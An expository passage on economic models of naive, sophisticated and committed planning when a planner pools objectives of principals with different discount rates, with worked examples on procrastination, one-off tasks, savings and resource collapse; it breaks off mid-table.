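# Naive, sophisticated and committed planning when a pooled objective is time-inconsistent

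## Why does a planner that pools several people's objectives change its mind?

A decision maker is time-inconsistent when its best plan today is no longer its best plan at a later date, even though nothing unexpected has happened in between. Economists and psychologists know this mainly from individuals, such as the smoker who always intends to quit next month. It also arises when one decision maker plans for several people who discount the future at different rates. *Collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2015) gives the examples of families deciding how much to save, partners dividing a firm's profits between payouts and investment, communities that own a natural resource, and countries that live off the proceeds of one. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) adds a household robot that serves Alice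 and her husband Bob. Even if each person is time-consistent, a planner that adds up their objectives with the same weights at every date will come to want something other than what it planned. What it does then depends on whether it foresaw the change and whether it can commit itself to a plan.

A planner's principals are the people or parties whose objectives it serves. They normally differ in patience. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021), a survey of the economic literature, cites a study of 80,000 people in 76 countries in which differences between people in the same country made up 86.5% of the variation in patience. Even couples have reason to differ. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) mentions an estimate from Canadian data that the remaining life expectancy of a 65-year-old man's wife is about 50% longer than his.

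### Discounting and pooling

Discounting means valuing a benefit less the later it comes. In the standard model, exponential discounting, a person multiplies a benefit's value by the same discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, for each period of delay. With δ = 0.9, a benefit keeps 90% of its value if it is delayed by one period and 81% if it is delayed by two. In continuous time, economists use a discount rate r instead and multiply the value by e^(−rt) for a delay of t.

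Write cₜ for what happens t periods from now, and uᵢ(cₜ) for what principal i gets out of it at that moment. Principal i then values the whole future at

Vᵢ = uᵢ(c₀) + δᵢuᵢ(c₁) + δᵢ²uᵢ(c₂) + …

and a planner with a pooled objective ranks futures by the weighted sum

W = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

where the weights wᵢ fix how much each principal's value counts. There is a good argument for adding up in this way. Pitis relies on a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi: if the principals and the planner all obey the standard axioms of choice under risk, and the planner is indifferent between two prospects whenever every principal is, then the planner's value must be a weighted sum of theirs, give or take a constant.

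Suppose now that the principals have the same tastes and differ only in patience. The sum then simplifies. The planner multiplies an outcome t periods away by

D(t) = w₁δ₁ᵗ + w₂δ₂ᵗ + …

which is the pooled discount function, the weighted average of the principals' own discount functions. With weights that add up to 1, D(0) = 1. The table shows it for two principals with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3 and equal weights.

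| Delay t | Patient principal, 0.9ᵗ | Impatient principal, 0.3ᵗ | Pooled, D(t) | D(t) as a share of D(t−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.027 | 0.378 | 84% |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.008 | 0.332 | 88% |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.002 | 0.296 | 89% |

Each principal's column falls by a constant proportion each period. The average of the two falls quickly at first and slowly later, because the impatient principal's term almost vanishes after two or three periods and nearly all of what remains comes from the patient principal's. An exponential discounter with the same initial factor, 0.6, would be down to 0.078 after five periods, about a quarter of the pooled figure.

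*Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2016) shows that any weighted average of different exponentials is strictly log-convex. The logarithm of D(t), plotted against time, slopes down and keeps flattening, whereas a single exponential gives a straight line. A given extra wait therefore matters less the further off it lies. The paper also cites a result of the economist Martin Weitzman, who used the same mathematics to average over uncertain discount rates. In the very long run the average falls at the lowest of the rates, so the planner eventually discounts at the rate of the most patient principal.

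If many principals have discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of their discount functions is exactly 1/(1 + t), the hyperbolic curve that behavioural economists use to describe impulsive individuals. Jackson and Yariv derive hyperbolic discounting from such a uniform spread. Conversely, *Failure of Smooth Pasting Principle and Nonexistence of Equilibrium Stopping Rules (2018)* cites Bernstein's 1928 theorem that a continuous discount function is a mixture of exponentials exactly when its successive derivatives alternate in sign. The shape of such a curve doesn't show whether it describes one impulsive person or a group of people who each discount at a constant rate.

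In a small example from Jackson and Yariv, Constantine has a daily discount factor of 0.5, Patience has one of 0.8, and they choose together by adding up their values. Offered 10 units of value each today or 15 each tomorrow, they compare 10 + 10 = 20 with 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 and take the 10. If both offers are moved a day later, they compare 10 × 1.3 = 13 with 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35 and plan to wait for the 15. Individually, neither would change their mind. Constantine would always take the 10, since 15 a day later is worth only 7.5 to him, and Patience would always wait, since it is worth 12 to her. Together, however, they plan on Monday to turn down 10 on Tuesday and wait for 15 on Wednesday, but on Tuesday the sums are again 20 and 19.5, so they take the 10.

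### Consistency, invariance and stationarity

The couple's reversal depends on their using equal weights again when they add up on Tuesday. To see why this matters, we need to distinguish three properties of preferences, which Millner and Heal (2018) define in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, following earlier work by Yoram Halevy. Let Vₛ(c) be the value that the planner places, at date s, on a future c that starts at that date, and let (a, c) be the future that begins with outcome a and continues with c.

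| Property | Condition, for all a, c and c′ | Applied to the couple |
|---|---|---|
| Time consistency | Vₛ(a, c) ≥ Vₛ(a, c′) exactly when Vₛ₊₁(c) ≥ Vₛ₊₁(c′) | Monday's and Tuesday's rankings of "10 on Tuesday or 15 on Wednesday" agree |
| Time invariance | Vₛ(c) ≥ Vₛ(c′) exactly when Vₛ₊₁(c) ≥ Vₛ₊₁(c′) | Monday's and Tuesday's rankings of "10 today or 15 tomorrow" agree |
| Stationarity | Vₛ(a, c) ≥ Vₛ(a, c′) exactly when Vₛ(c) ≥ Vₛ(c′) | On Monday, the rankings of "10 today or 15 tomorrow" and "10 tomorrow or 15 the day after" agree |

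Consistency means that a plan that is best now stays best later. Invariance means that the planner ranks futures in the same way at every date, counting from that date. Stationarity concerns how two rankings that the planner makes on the same day compare.

Any two of the properties imply the third. Suppose the couple were both consistent and invariant. Consistency means they would rank "10 on Tuesday or 15 on Wednesday" the same way on Monday and on Tuesday. On Tuesday, that choice becomes "10 today or 15 tomorrow". Invariance means they would rank it as they ranked "10 today or 15 tomorrow" on Monday. So on Monday they would rank both pairs the same way, which is stationarity. But the couple's sums violate stationarity, as does every pooled discount function with unequal discount factors, because stationarity requires a function that falls by a constant proportion. A pooled planner can therefore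 keep consistency or invariance, but not both.

A single exponential discounter never faces this choice. Pakhnin explains that at the second date such a person's objective is u(c₁) + δu(c₂) + …, which is the first date's objective with the first term removed and the rest divided by δ. Dividing by a constant doesn't change how plans rank, so the old plan is still the best one, and it makes no difference whether the person can commit to it. Pakhnin infers that describing a decision maker by one objective was always misleading. A decision maker has a sequence of objectives, one for each date, and with several principals it matters which sequence the planner uses.

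Jackson and Yariv prove that every Pareto efficient way of pooling different discount factors is time-inconsistent unless one principal dictates. Millner and Heal object that the theorem assumes time invariance. The same assumption affects how to interpret the laboratory evidence. Jackson and Yariv asked subjects to choose payment streams on behalf of groups whose members had different discount factors, and classed three quarters of these planners as present-biased and fewer than 2% as time-consistent. In the version of the experiment that Millner and Heal discuss, subjects compared, for example, 105 at once with 160 a period later, and then the same two amounts with both delayed by a period. Nearly all of them violated stationarity. To test consistency, the experimenters would have had to pay the group its first instalment and then ask the same planner again about the remainder, which they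 did not do. The experiment shows that people who plan for a mixed group discount as D(t) predicts, but not whether they would later overturn their own plans.

### What has to happen to the weights

Which of the two properties survives depends entirely on the weights. Let them change with the date, and write wᵢ(s) for principal i's weight at date s. Now compare, at date s, two futures that share their first outcome a and differ afterwards. The shared outcome cancels. Everything after it lies one period further away than it will at date s + 1, so each principal's value for it carries an extra factor δᵢ, and the planner ranks the two continuations by

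w₁(s)δ₁V₁ + w₂(s)δ₂V₂ + …

At date s + 1, when a has happened, the planner ranks the same continuations by

w₁(s+1)V₁ + w₂(s+1)V₂ + …

The rankings agree for every pair of continuations if each new weight wᵢ(s+1) is proportional to wᵢ(s)δᵢ. Starting from date 0, repeating the step and rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1, one gets

wᵢ(s) = wᵢ(0)δᵢˢ / (w₁(0)δ₁ˢ + w₂(0)δ₂ˢ + …)

Time consistency thus requires each principal's weight to shrink in proportion to that principal's discount function. But time invariance requires the weights to stay constant, since the Vᵢ have the same form at every date and changing the weights would change the ranking. No set of weights can meet both requirements if at least two principals with different discount factors have nonzero weight. This is Millner and Heal's lemma, and most of what follows depends on it.

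The "only if" does not always hold. In a correction with the same title as the original article, *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Ma (2023) shows that shrinking weights are always sufficient for consistency. They are also necessary if all the principals' discount rates are distinct, but not always if some principals share a rate. An exception might arise when two principals have the same tastes and the same discount factor, because the planner can then shift weight from one to the other without changing any ranking. For two principals who discount differently, the lemma holds as stated.

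We can check the lemma with Constantine and Patience, who start on Monday with weights of 1 and 1. If the weights shrink as the lemma requires, they are 0.5 and 0.8 on Tuesday. Taking 10 on Tuesday is then worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13, and waiting until Wednesday for 15 is worth 15 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 13.35. These values are the same as Monday's, so the couple wait, as planned. If the weights return to 1 and 1 on Tuesday, the values are 20 and 19.5, and the couple abandon the plan and take the 10.

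Only the ratio between the weights matters, and it can change quickly. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3, the patient principal's share of the total weight rises from 50% at the first date to 75% at the next, then to 90% and 96%. In *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, Alcalá (2016) updates the weights one step at a time, multiplying each by its principal's discount factor and dividing by μ, the weighted mean of all the factors at that date. The pooled discount function is also multiplied by μ over the same step. With weights of 75% and 25%, for instance, μ is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75, the 75% in the table above. The slowing fall of D(t) and the shift in the weights are therefore the same fact: by discounting the distant future gently, the planner is already, at the first date, giving the patient principal most of the say over it. In Alcalá's model, where a group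 saves in common and each member consumes separately, the shift follows from the conditions for a Pareto efficient plan, one that the planner cannot change to benefit one principal without harming another.

Millner and Heal show that a planner with drifting weights ranks futures exactly as a planner would that kept the weights constant but applied them to each principal's lifetime value, counted from the first date and including the past. The past cannot be changed, so it drops out of every comparison, and what remains of each principal's value carries the discount δᵢˢ for the time since the start. A shrinking weight therefore need not be seen as a penalty for impatience. In their 2015 paper, Millner and Heal explain that a consistent planner always counts time from one chosen date, while an invariant planner starts counting afresh at every date. Whether fixed or drifting weights are fairer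 is an ethical question. The principals' own choices cannot settle it, because a person who discounts exponentially is both consistent and invariant. There is some evidence that weights drift in real groups. In a 2014 study of household spending that Millner and Heal reinterpret, Adams and colleagues rejected the model in which a household has one discount factor and fixed weights, and found considerable support for weights that move as the lemma requires.

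### Ways of acting

Economists distinguish naive, sophisticated and committed planners, which can all start from the same pooled objective with the same weights. They differ in whether the weights later change and whether the planner expects them to.

A committed planner fixes a whole plan at the first date and carries it out, so it behaves as if the weights it puts on people's objectives drifted over time. If the weights do drift, the planner still prefers its original plan at each later date and needs no commitment device, which is an arrangement that removes later options or penalizes them. If the weights would otherwise return to their starting values, it needs such a device to keep to the plan.

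At each date, a naive planner makes the plan that is best by its current objective and wrongly expects to follow it. It resets the weights on people's objectives at every date, but its plan is right only for a planner that lets those weights drift. At the first date, it makes the same plan as a committed planner, so the two can't yet be told apart.

A sophisticated planner also resets its weights, but it foresees the reset. It treats itself at each later date as a separate decision maker, or "self", with its own objective. It correctly predicts what those selves will do and chooses its best response. The resulting plan is a Markov equilibrium if each self's choice depends only on the current state, and a history-dependent equilibrium if later selves respond to what earlier ones did. The planner can use such responses to discipline itself without an outside commitment device.

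### Three problems

We can measure the differences in three small problems, each with one patient and one impatient principal, weighted equally. The planner computes each value below at the first date, assuming that it will carry out the plan being valued.

The play-or-work problem comes from Pitis, who calls it the "Procrastinator's Peril" and presents it as a conflict between two objectives of one agent. Here, each objective belongs to a different principal. In every period, forever, the planner chooses play or work. Play gives 0.5 to the impatient principal, whose discount factor is 0.5. Work gives 0.3 to the patient principal, whose discount factor is 0.9. Each principal cares about only one activity, so there is no common D(t), and the planner adds the two values, each with weight 1.

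| Plan | Calculation | Value at the first date |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

Comparing play and work period by period shows that the best plan is to play once and work ever after. In the present period, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. One period ahead, play is worth 0.25 and work 0.27. Play continues to lose value faster than work, so it is worth more only in the present period. For the plan to remain the best one at the second date, the weights would have to change from 1 and 1 to 0.5 and 0.9.

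In the one-off task, the planner can do a single job once. The job costs 1 when the planner does it and pays 2.5 one period later, and both principals share in the cost and the payment alike. Their discount factors are 0.9 and 0.3, which give the pooled discount function in the first table (1, 0.6, 0.45, 0.378). Doing the job now is worth −1 + 2.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. Doing it next period is worth −0.6 + 2.5 × 0.45 = 0.525, and doing it the period after that is worth −0.45 + 2.5 × 0.378 = 0.495. Never doing it is worth 0, so the planner's best plan is to do the job next period.

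Neither principal would choose this delay alone. If the planner does the job now, it is worth −1 + 2.5 × 0.9 = 1.25 to the patient principal, and any delay reduces that value. It is worth −1 + 2.5 × 0.3 = −0.25 to the impatient principal, who would prefer that the job never be done. Delaying the job by one period multiplies each value by that principal's own discount factor. The impatient principal's loss falls by 70%, from 0.25 to 0.075, while the patient principal's gain falls by only 10%, from 1.25 to 1.125. The loss shrinks by 0.175 and the gain by 0.125, so the planner does better by waiting. A second period of delay would reduce the loss by only another 0.0525 and the gain by another 0.1125, so the planner would do worse by waiting again. Delay therefore helps the impatient principal most, relative to what the patient principal loses, when the job is imminent.

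The savings problem is closer to the cases that economists usually study. Two principals live off a common stock that earns no interest. They consume together, in the sense that both enjoy the whole of whatever the planner takes out, as two people enjoy the same heated house. Each gets ln(c) from consumption at rate c, the logarithmic form under which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value. Time is continuous, and the discount rates are 1% and 5% a year, so that

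D(t) = ½e^(−0.01t) + ½e^(−0.05t)

This function initially falls at 3% a year, the simple average of the two rates. The rate of decline drops to 2.6% after ten years and 1.5% after fifty, and then approaches 1%.

In the best plan, a little more consumption must be worth the same at every date, or the planner could gain by moving some from one date to another. With logarithmic value, an extra unit at time t is worth D(t)/c(t), so planned consumption is proportional to D(t). The integral of D over all time is ½ × (100 + 20) = 60, so the planner begins by consuming one sixtieth of the stock a year, or 1.67%. The patient principal alone would begin with 1%, the impatient one with 5%, and a planner that discounted at the average rate of 3% would begin with 3%. Averaging the discount functions gives much lower initial consumption than averaging the rates because the function that declines more slowly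 makes up most of D at distant dates.

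## What happens when the planner replans at every date without foreseeing it?

A naive planner first departs from the committed plan at the second date. Strotz (1955) was the first to analyse the naive planner's later choices, in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He considered one person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a lifetime, chooses the plan that looks best today, and is free to reconsider it later. Someone who discounts at a changing rate, and doesn't recognise that this makes them time-inconsistent, keeps revising the plan. Strotz called such a person a spendthrift.

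Strotz saw nothing irrational in dropping yesterday's plan, because "to-day he is a different person with a new discount function". But it is irrational not to expect the change. He compared the successive selves to brothers who each care about a weighted sum of everyone's well-being. Each year the oldest divides the income from an estate, then dies, and the next oldest takes over. With a pooled objective, the principals stay the same and the planner's weights return to their starting values, but the effect on the plan is similar.

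### The procedure

A naive planner repeats three steps at every date:

1. Find the plan with the highest pooled value from today onwards, using the usual weights and assuming that the whole plan will go ahead.
2. Carry out the plan's first action.
3. At the next date, discard the rest of the plan and return to step 1 from wherever things now stand.

The mistake is the assumption in step 1. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a naive agent as one that assumes its future self will give options the same discounted values as its present self does. For a planner whose principals have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3, this means expecting the patient principal to have 75% of the weight at the next date, but when that date comes, the planner gives that principal only 50%. The same steps describe a program that recomputes its best plan at every date from a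 pooled objective with fixed weights.

In the play-or-work problem, the best plan at the first date is to play once and then work forever, which is worth 3.20. The planner plays. At the second date it has the same options and the same weights, so playing once more and then working is again worth 3.20, and working at once only 3.00. It plays again, and continues to do so forever, always intending to start work in the next period. Strotz called this the "mañana effect". Playing forever is worth 1.00, the lowest value among the four plans that Pitis compares. (It is not quite the worst path of all, since working once and then playing forever would be worth 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.80.)

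In the one-off task, doing the job next period is worth 0.525 and doing it now is worth 0.5, so the planner waits. A period later it faces the same two values and waits again. It never does the job and ends up with 0, although at every date it prefers doing the job immediately to never doing it.

The planner makes a plan at each date that is optimal at that date, but carries out only its first action before replanning. The resulting sequence of actions is not optimal from the planner's standpoint at any date.

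Playing forever and never doing the one-off task is what the impatient principal wanted from the start. It gives them 1.00, the most that any plan could, and gives the patient principal nothing. The original plan would have given the impatient principal 0.5 and the patient principal 2.7. This happens even though the planner weights both equally at every date, because a naive planner carries out only the first action of each plan. The impatient principal's stake is mostly in that action, while the patient principal gets their way in the later part.

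Even so, a naive planner doesn't always side with the impatient principal. If the job pays b instead of 2.5, doing it now is at least as good as waiting one period when −1 + 0.6b ≥ −0.6 + 0.45b, that is, when b is at least 2.67. Alone, the patient principal would want the job done for any payment above 1.11, and the impatient one only above 3.33. For payments between 2.67 and 3.33, the planner does the job at once against the impatient principal's wishes. For payments between 1.67 and 2.67, the planner never does the job, even though doing it at once has a positive pooled value. In the savings problem, where the planner chooses an amount and not just a date, it keeps consuming one sixtieth of the remaining stock each year instead of slowing down as planned.

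The outcome also depends on how often the planner reconsiders. Strotz's spendthrift follows each plan until the next review, so actual consumption over a lifetime consists of the first part of each successive plan. If the planner in the play-or-work problem reviewed its plan only at every second date, it would alternate between play and work, which is worth 2.09 at the first date. With a review at every tenth date, it would work nine periods out of ten, raising the value to 3.04. In the one-off task, the planner would do the job at the second date as intended if it skipped that date's review.

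### Naive stopping

The one-off task is a stopping problem, in which the only decision is when to act. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (Hu and Zhou, 2024) analyses a version with a deadline. Acting costs c at once and brings a reward v later. The agent multiplies future costs and rewards by β, a number below 1, and each period of delay reduces the reward by k. Acting now is worth βv − c and acting next period is worth β(v − k − c), so the agent prefers to wait whenever (1 − β)c is greater than βk. This condition is the same at every date, so a naive agent that waits at first keeps waiting until the deadline forces it to act.

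A deadline would have a similar effect on the one-off task. If date 10 were the last date for doing the task, the planner would wait until then, compare 0.5 with nothing, and do it. Judged from date 0, that outcome is worth 0.218, which is less than half the value of acting at once but better than never acting.

If the reward comes first instead of the cost, a naive planner acts too early. For example, Constantine and Patience plan on Monday to wait for the 15 but take the 10 on Tuesday. In Hu and Zhou's version, the reward grows with every period of waiting. An agent that initially plans to wait until the last date may stop some periods earlier, once the remaining growth is too small to make up for the factor β.

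Naive stopping can occur without unusual discounting, because some gamblers overweight small probabilities, which can also make their preferences inconsistent. Hu and Zhou explain that such a gambler may enter a casino planning to continue after gains and leave after losses, and then do the opposite. In *Who Are I*, a survey of research on time inconsistency, He and Zhou (2021) caution that a naive strategy is not always worse than a sophisticated one. They cite work by Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin on problems with an immediate reward, in which people who foresee their own later impatience may give in sooner than people who don't.

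### Clean investment and fish stocks

Winkler (2004) applied the idea to environmental policy in *Intertemporal efficiency and equity under hyperbolic preferences*. In his model, each generation values its own welfare and that of its successors, with a discount rate that declines over time. Each generation can use all its labour in a polluting industry, or set some aside to build clean equipment that is ready one period later. With a declining discount rate, it can be best to put off the first investment and make it later, which is never the case with a constant rate.

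Winkler proves that if the first naive generation plans to leave the investment until later, no generation ever makes it. Every later generation makes the same comparison as the first, with the same immediate cost but fewer periods left in which the equipment would be useful, so if investing was not worthwhile for the first generation, it is even less so for later ones.

In Winkler's numerical example of 25 generations, the committed plan begins to invest in the second period, and every generation is better off than under naive replanning. Commitment raises the first generation's welfare from 27.91 to 27.99 and the tenth's from 20.23 to 20.97. Winkler notes that commitment need not benefit every generation under other assumptions. The endless delay under naive replanning depends on the assumption that pollution does harm only in the period when it is emitted. If pollution accumulated, the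 delay would eventually end. Winkler suggests that the model may explain why the United States agreed to the Kyoto protocol on greenhouse gases in 1997 and then declined to ratify it, but the change of president in 2001 could also explain this.

When a resource can die out, a naive planner may do damage it can't undo. According to *Optimal harvesting of fish stocks under a time-varying discount rate* (2011), a planner with a declining discount rate harvests heavily in the early years, while the rate is high, and intends to let the stock recover once the rate is lower. This can work if the planner keeps to the plan. But a planner that keeps restarting the calculation applies the high early rate each time, and this can reduce the stock so far that the optimal policy from then on is to harvest it to extinction.

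*Hyperbolic discounting and resource collapse* (2003) shows such a collapse in a model with only three periods. It occurs if the stock is already near the minimum at which it can survive and its rate of regeneration is within a certain range. The planner doesn't foresee the collapse because it always plans to reduce consumption. *Behavioural Economics, Hyperbolic Discounting and Environmental Policy* (Hepburn, Duncan and Papachristodoulou, 2010) likewise finds that a planner that can't commit to its plan can be tempted to re-evaluate it, leading to a collapse it never intended. The 2003 and 2011 papers relate their results to the collapse of the Peruvian anchovy fishery, and the 2003 paper also discusses Atlantic cod. Competition between fishing fleets could also have caused these collapses, so they illustrate the mechanism more than they confirm it.

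The damage comes from restarting the discount schedule at each date, not from the declining rate itself. *Hyperbolic discounting and the time‐consistent solution of three canonical environmental problems* examines a planner that discounts at declining rates but in a time-consistent way. Extinction is then impossible, however high the initial rate, and the stock settles at the level that gives the maximum yield. Under a constant discount rate, extinction is a threat.

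### Declining rates in public appraisal

The same problem arises for a government that appraises long-lived projects with declining discount rates and restarts the schedule at every review. Suppose the rate is 4% a year for the first 30 years after an appraisal and 2% a year after that. A project would start in 30 years at a cost of 100 and bring benefits of 250 another 30 years later. Today's appraisal discounts the benefits back to the starting date at 2%, which makes them worth 250/1.02³⁰ = 138 at that date, so the project passes. When the starting date arrives, a new appraisal discounts the same 30 years at 4%. The benefits are now worth 250/1.04³⁰ = 77, and the project fails, although neither its costs nor its benefits have changed. Had the reviewers kept to the original schedule, they would have used 2% and approved it.

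*Hyperbolic discounting and resource collapse* advises governments to think carefully before using hyperbolic discounting in policy. Winkler's 2006 working paper, *Now or Never*, also questions its use in cost-benefit analysis.

Whether a fresh start is a mistake depends on why the discount rate declines. In their survey *Intertemporal Choice*, Ericson and Laibson (2018) discuss a person who discounts future rewards only because something might prevent them from arriving. If the risk per period is constant but unknown, the person averages over the possible risks, and the resulting discount rate is lower for more distant rewards. Each period without a loss is evidence that the risk is low, and a person who updates on this evidence remains time-consistent.

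The arithmetic is the same as for a planner whose weights drift towards the patient principal, except that probabilities replace the weights. A government that reapplied its original schedule in this case would be ignoring what it had learned. If the schedule declines because citizens differ in patience, the government gains no such evidence as time passes, and its plan stays consistent only if it decides to let the weights drift.

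### Partial naivety

So far the planner has been completely unaware that its weights will reset. O'Donoghue and Rabin also considered people who foresee part of their inconsistency. In Ericson and Laibson's definition, a present-biased person multiplies everything after the present by β, in addition to exponential discounting, and expects their later selves to use a factor β̂. A fully naive person has β̂ = 1 and so expects later selves to have no bias. A sophisticated person has β̂ = β and so predicts the bias correctly. A partially naive person has a β̂ between β and 1, and so knows about the bias but underestimates it.

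The corresponding quantity for a pooled planner is the share of the weight that it expects the patient principal to have at the next date. In the one-off task, a fully naive planner expects 75% and a sophisticated one 50%. If the expected share is x, a self with those weights would assign a value of 1.25x − 0.25(1 − x) to doing the job immediately and 1.125x − 0.075(1 − x) to doing it one period later. It would act immediately if x were at least 7/12, or about 58%. A planner that expects a share between 58% and 75% therefore predicts that it will do the job next period, so it waits, and it never does the job. It can foresee up to two thirds of the change in its weights and still behave like a fully naive planner.

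Below 58%, the planner expects that its next self will also be tempted to wait. Its prediction then depends on what it thinks that self will expect of later selves. These chains of expectations make partial naivety harder to analyse. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019), which covers what an observer can infer from the dates at which people complete tasks, limits one of its proofs to fully naive and fully sophisticated agents because the equations become non-linear for partially naive ones.

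### Learning from broken plans

A planner would presumably notice after a while that it never does what it planned. Strotz thought that people who keep breaking their plans may learn to distrust themselves, and that parents and social pressure teach most of us to plan consistently. Hu and Zhou formalized this kind of learning with an agent that faces the same stopping problem again and again. In each round, the agent expects its later selves to do what they did in the round before, and chooses its best action at every date on that basis. If the last date is T, its behaviour matches that of a sophisticated agent after at most T − 1 rounds.

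The path there can be erratic. The table applies their procedure to the one-off task, which the planner can do no later than date 10.

| Rounds of learning | Date on which the planner does the job |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 |
| 9 or more | 0 |

After the first attempt, the planner expects that if it waits, it will wait until date 10. That is worth only 0.218, so it does the job at once. In the next round, it expects to act at once at date 1 too, so waiting one period for 0.525 seems safe. It reasons the same way at each date through date 7. At date 8, it expects that waiting would delay the job until date 10, which is worth 0.495, so it acts. Its expectations become correct from the last date backwards, one date per round. Without a deadline, there is no last date to start from, and the planner would alternate forever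 between acting at once and never acting.

This procedure also requires a lot of information. The planner has to meet the same problem many times and know what it would have done at dates it never reached because it had already acted. A government that reviews a climate policy once a decade gets few such observations, and can attribute each broken plan to changed circumstances. Ericson and Laibson say it is an open question why people don't learn to anticipate their own behaviour. They add that people may underestimate their procrastination for reasons other than naivety about their preferences, such as poor memory or overconfidence about how much effort a task will take.

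Learning does not always change what the planner does. In the play-or-work problem, a planner that has watched itself play at every date will expect to play at every later date, whatever it does now. It then compares 0.5 for playing today with 0.3 for working today, and plays. It has stopped making plans that it won't keep, but the patient principal still gets nothing. Winkler (2009), in *Now or Never*, reaches a similar conclusion about environmental investment. Whether or not the generations in his model know that their preferences are inconsistent, in the long run they get stuck where none invests, although all would prefer more investment.

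## What does a planner do that foresees its own changes of mind?

Strotz saw two options for a planner that can predict its own later behaviour. It can bind its later selves or, if it has no means of doing so, it can reject every plan that they would abandon and look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". He called the second strategy consistent planning. It treats the later selves' refusal to follow a plan as a constraint, in addition to the planner's budget. In the one-off task, for example, the best plan is to do the job next period, but that plan is available only if the planner will actually do the job then.

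### Strotz's solution and Pollak's correction

Strotz tried to work out the consistent plan for a person who draws on a fixed stock, as in the savings problem. He let the planner control its consumption for a brief interval and took consumption at every other date as given. Because the stock is limited, this fixes total consumption during the interval, and the planner can only decide how to spread it. Over a very short interval, that decision depends only on how steeply the discount function falls at the start. Strotz concluded that the planner should behave like an exponential discounter with that initial rate. In the savings problem that rate is 3% a year, so the planner would consume 3% of the remaining stock each year.

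This solution leaves out a self's most important decision, how much of the stock to pass on. If the planner expects its later selves to consume 3% of whatever is left, its own best choice is still to consume only one sixtieth of the stock, or 1.67%, as the derivation below shows. The planner would not follow Strotz's plan, so the plan fails his own test.

Robert Pollak published a correction in 1968. Encarnacion, in *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem*, describes Pollak's procedure, which works backwards from a finite list of dates at which the planner can revise its plan:

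1. For the last revision date, find the best path from then on for every amount of stock that might be left.
2. For the revision date before it, find the best path among those that continue as step 1 predicts.
3. Repeat this until the first date, and then let the revision dates move closer and closer together.

With logarithmic value, a planner that foresees its own changes of mind follows the same path as a naive planner. This path differs from Strotz's. Encarnacion reports that Strotz apparently accepted the criticism.

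Encarnacion himself objected that the procedure restricts later decisions in advance, and that a planner able to do this would not need a consistent plan. But the procedure restricts only what the present self may expect. Each later self still chooses freely, given the stock it inherits, and the present self predicts that choice correctly.

Encarnacion proposed instead to replace the discount function with the exponential that gives the present the same weight relative to the whole future. In the savings problem, D(t) adds up to 60 over all time, and so does an exponential with a rate of 1/60. His method therefore gives Pollak's answer here, but the two answers differ when value is not logarithmic.

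### A game among selves

Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, writes that Pollak's correction began a long debate about how to define equilibrium in a game between one person's successive selves. Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, analysed a nation's saving as a game between generations. In 1973, Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari treated the decision maker at each date as a separate player and looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

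The selves of a pooled planner are at odds only because each applies the same weights to values counted from its own date.

We can now define a Markov equilibrium formally. Let x be the state, meaning everything that affects what the planner can do from now on, such as the size of the stock or whether the job is still undone. If there is a last date, the state includes the current date. An action a in state x gives principal i a value of uᵢ(x, a) in the present period and leads to the state g(x, a). A rule σ assigns one action to every state. If all selves follow the rule, principal i's value from state x onwards is

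Vᵢ(x) = uᵢ(x, σ(x)) + δᵢVᵢ(g(x, σ(x)))

Now consider a self that can choose any action a, knowing that its successors will follow the rule. The pooled value of that action is

w₁[u₁(x, a) + δ₁V₁(g(x, a))] + w₂[u₂(x, a) + δ₂V₂(g(x, a))]

The rule is a Markov equilibrium if, in every state x, the action σ(x) maximizes this sum. This includes states that the planner never reaches if all goes as predicted, because each self needs to know what would happen if it chose a different action.

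The definition has a separate value for each principal. A single exponential discounter needs only one value for each future state, and would use the same value on arriving there. Here the present self multiplies V₁ and V₂ by different discount factors before adding them, whereas the next self adds them undiscounted. The two selves can therefore rank the same future states differently, so the present self has to predict the next self's choice rather than assume they would choose alike.

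Tyson complains that economists adopted the assumption of sophistication with too little thought. In an influential 1997 article, David Laibson called it standard practice to model a consumer as a sequence of selves playing a game, and cited three theoretical papers, including Pollak's. Tyson points out that none of them examined whether sophistication was a suitable assumption for any practical problem. The papers show what follows from perfect foresight, but not whether people or any other planners have it.

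### The one-off task with a last date

If the one-off task has a last date, we can find the sophisticated plan by backward induction. We work out what the last self would do, then what the self before it would do given that, and so on. Suppose the last date is 10. Any self values doing the job at once at 0.5, doing it one period later at 0.525, and doing it two periods later at 0.495.

| Date | If the planner waits, the job gets done at | Value of waiting | Value of acting | Choice |
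|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | never | 0 | 0.5 | act |
| 9 | date 10 | 0.525 | 0.5 | wait |
| 8 | date 10 | 0.495 | 0.5 | act |
| 7 | date 8 | 0.525 | 0.5 | wait |
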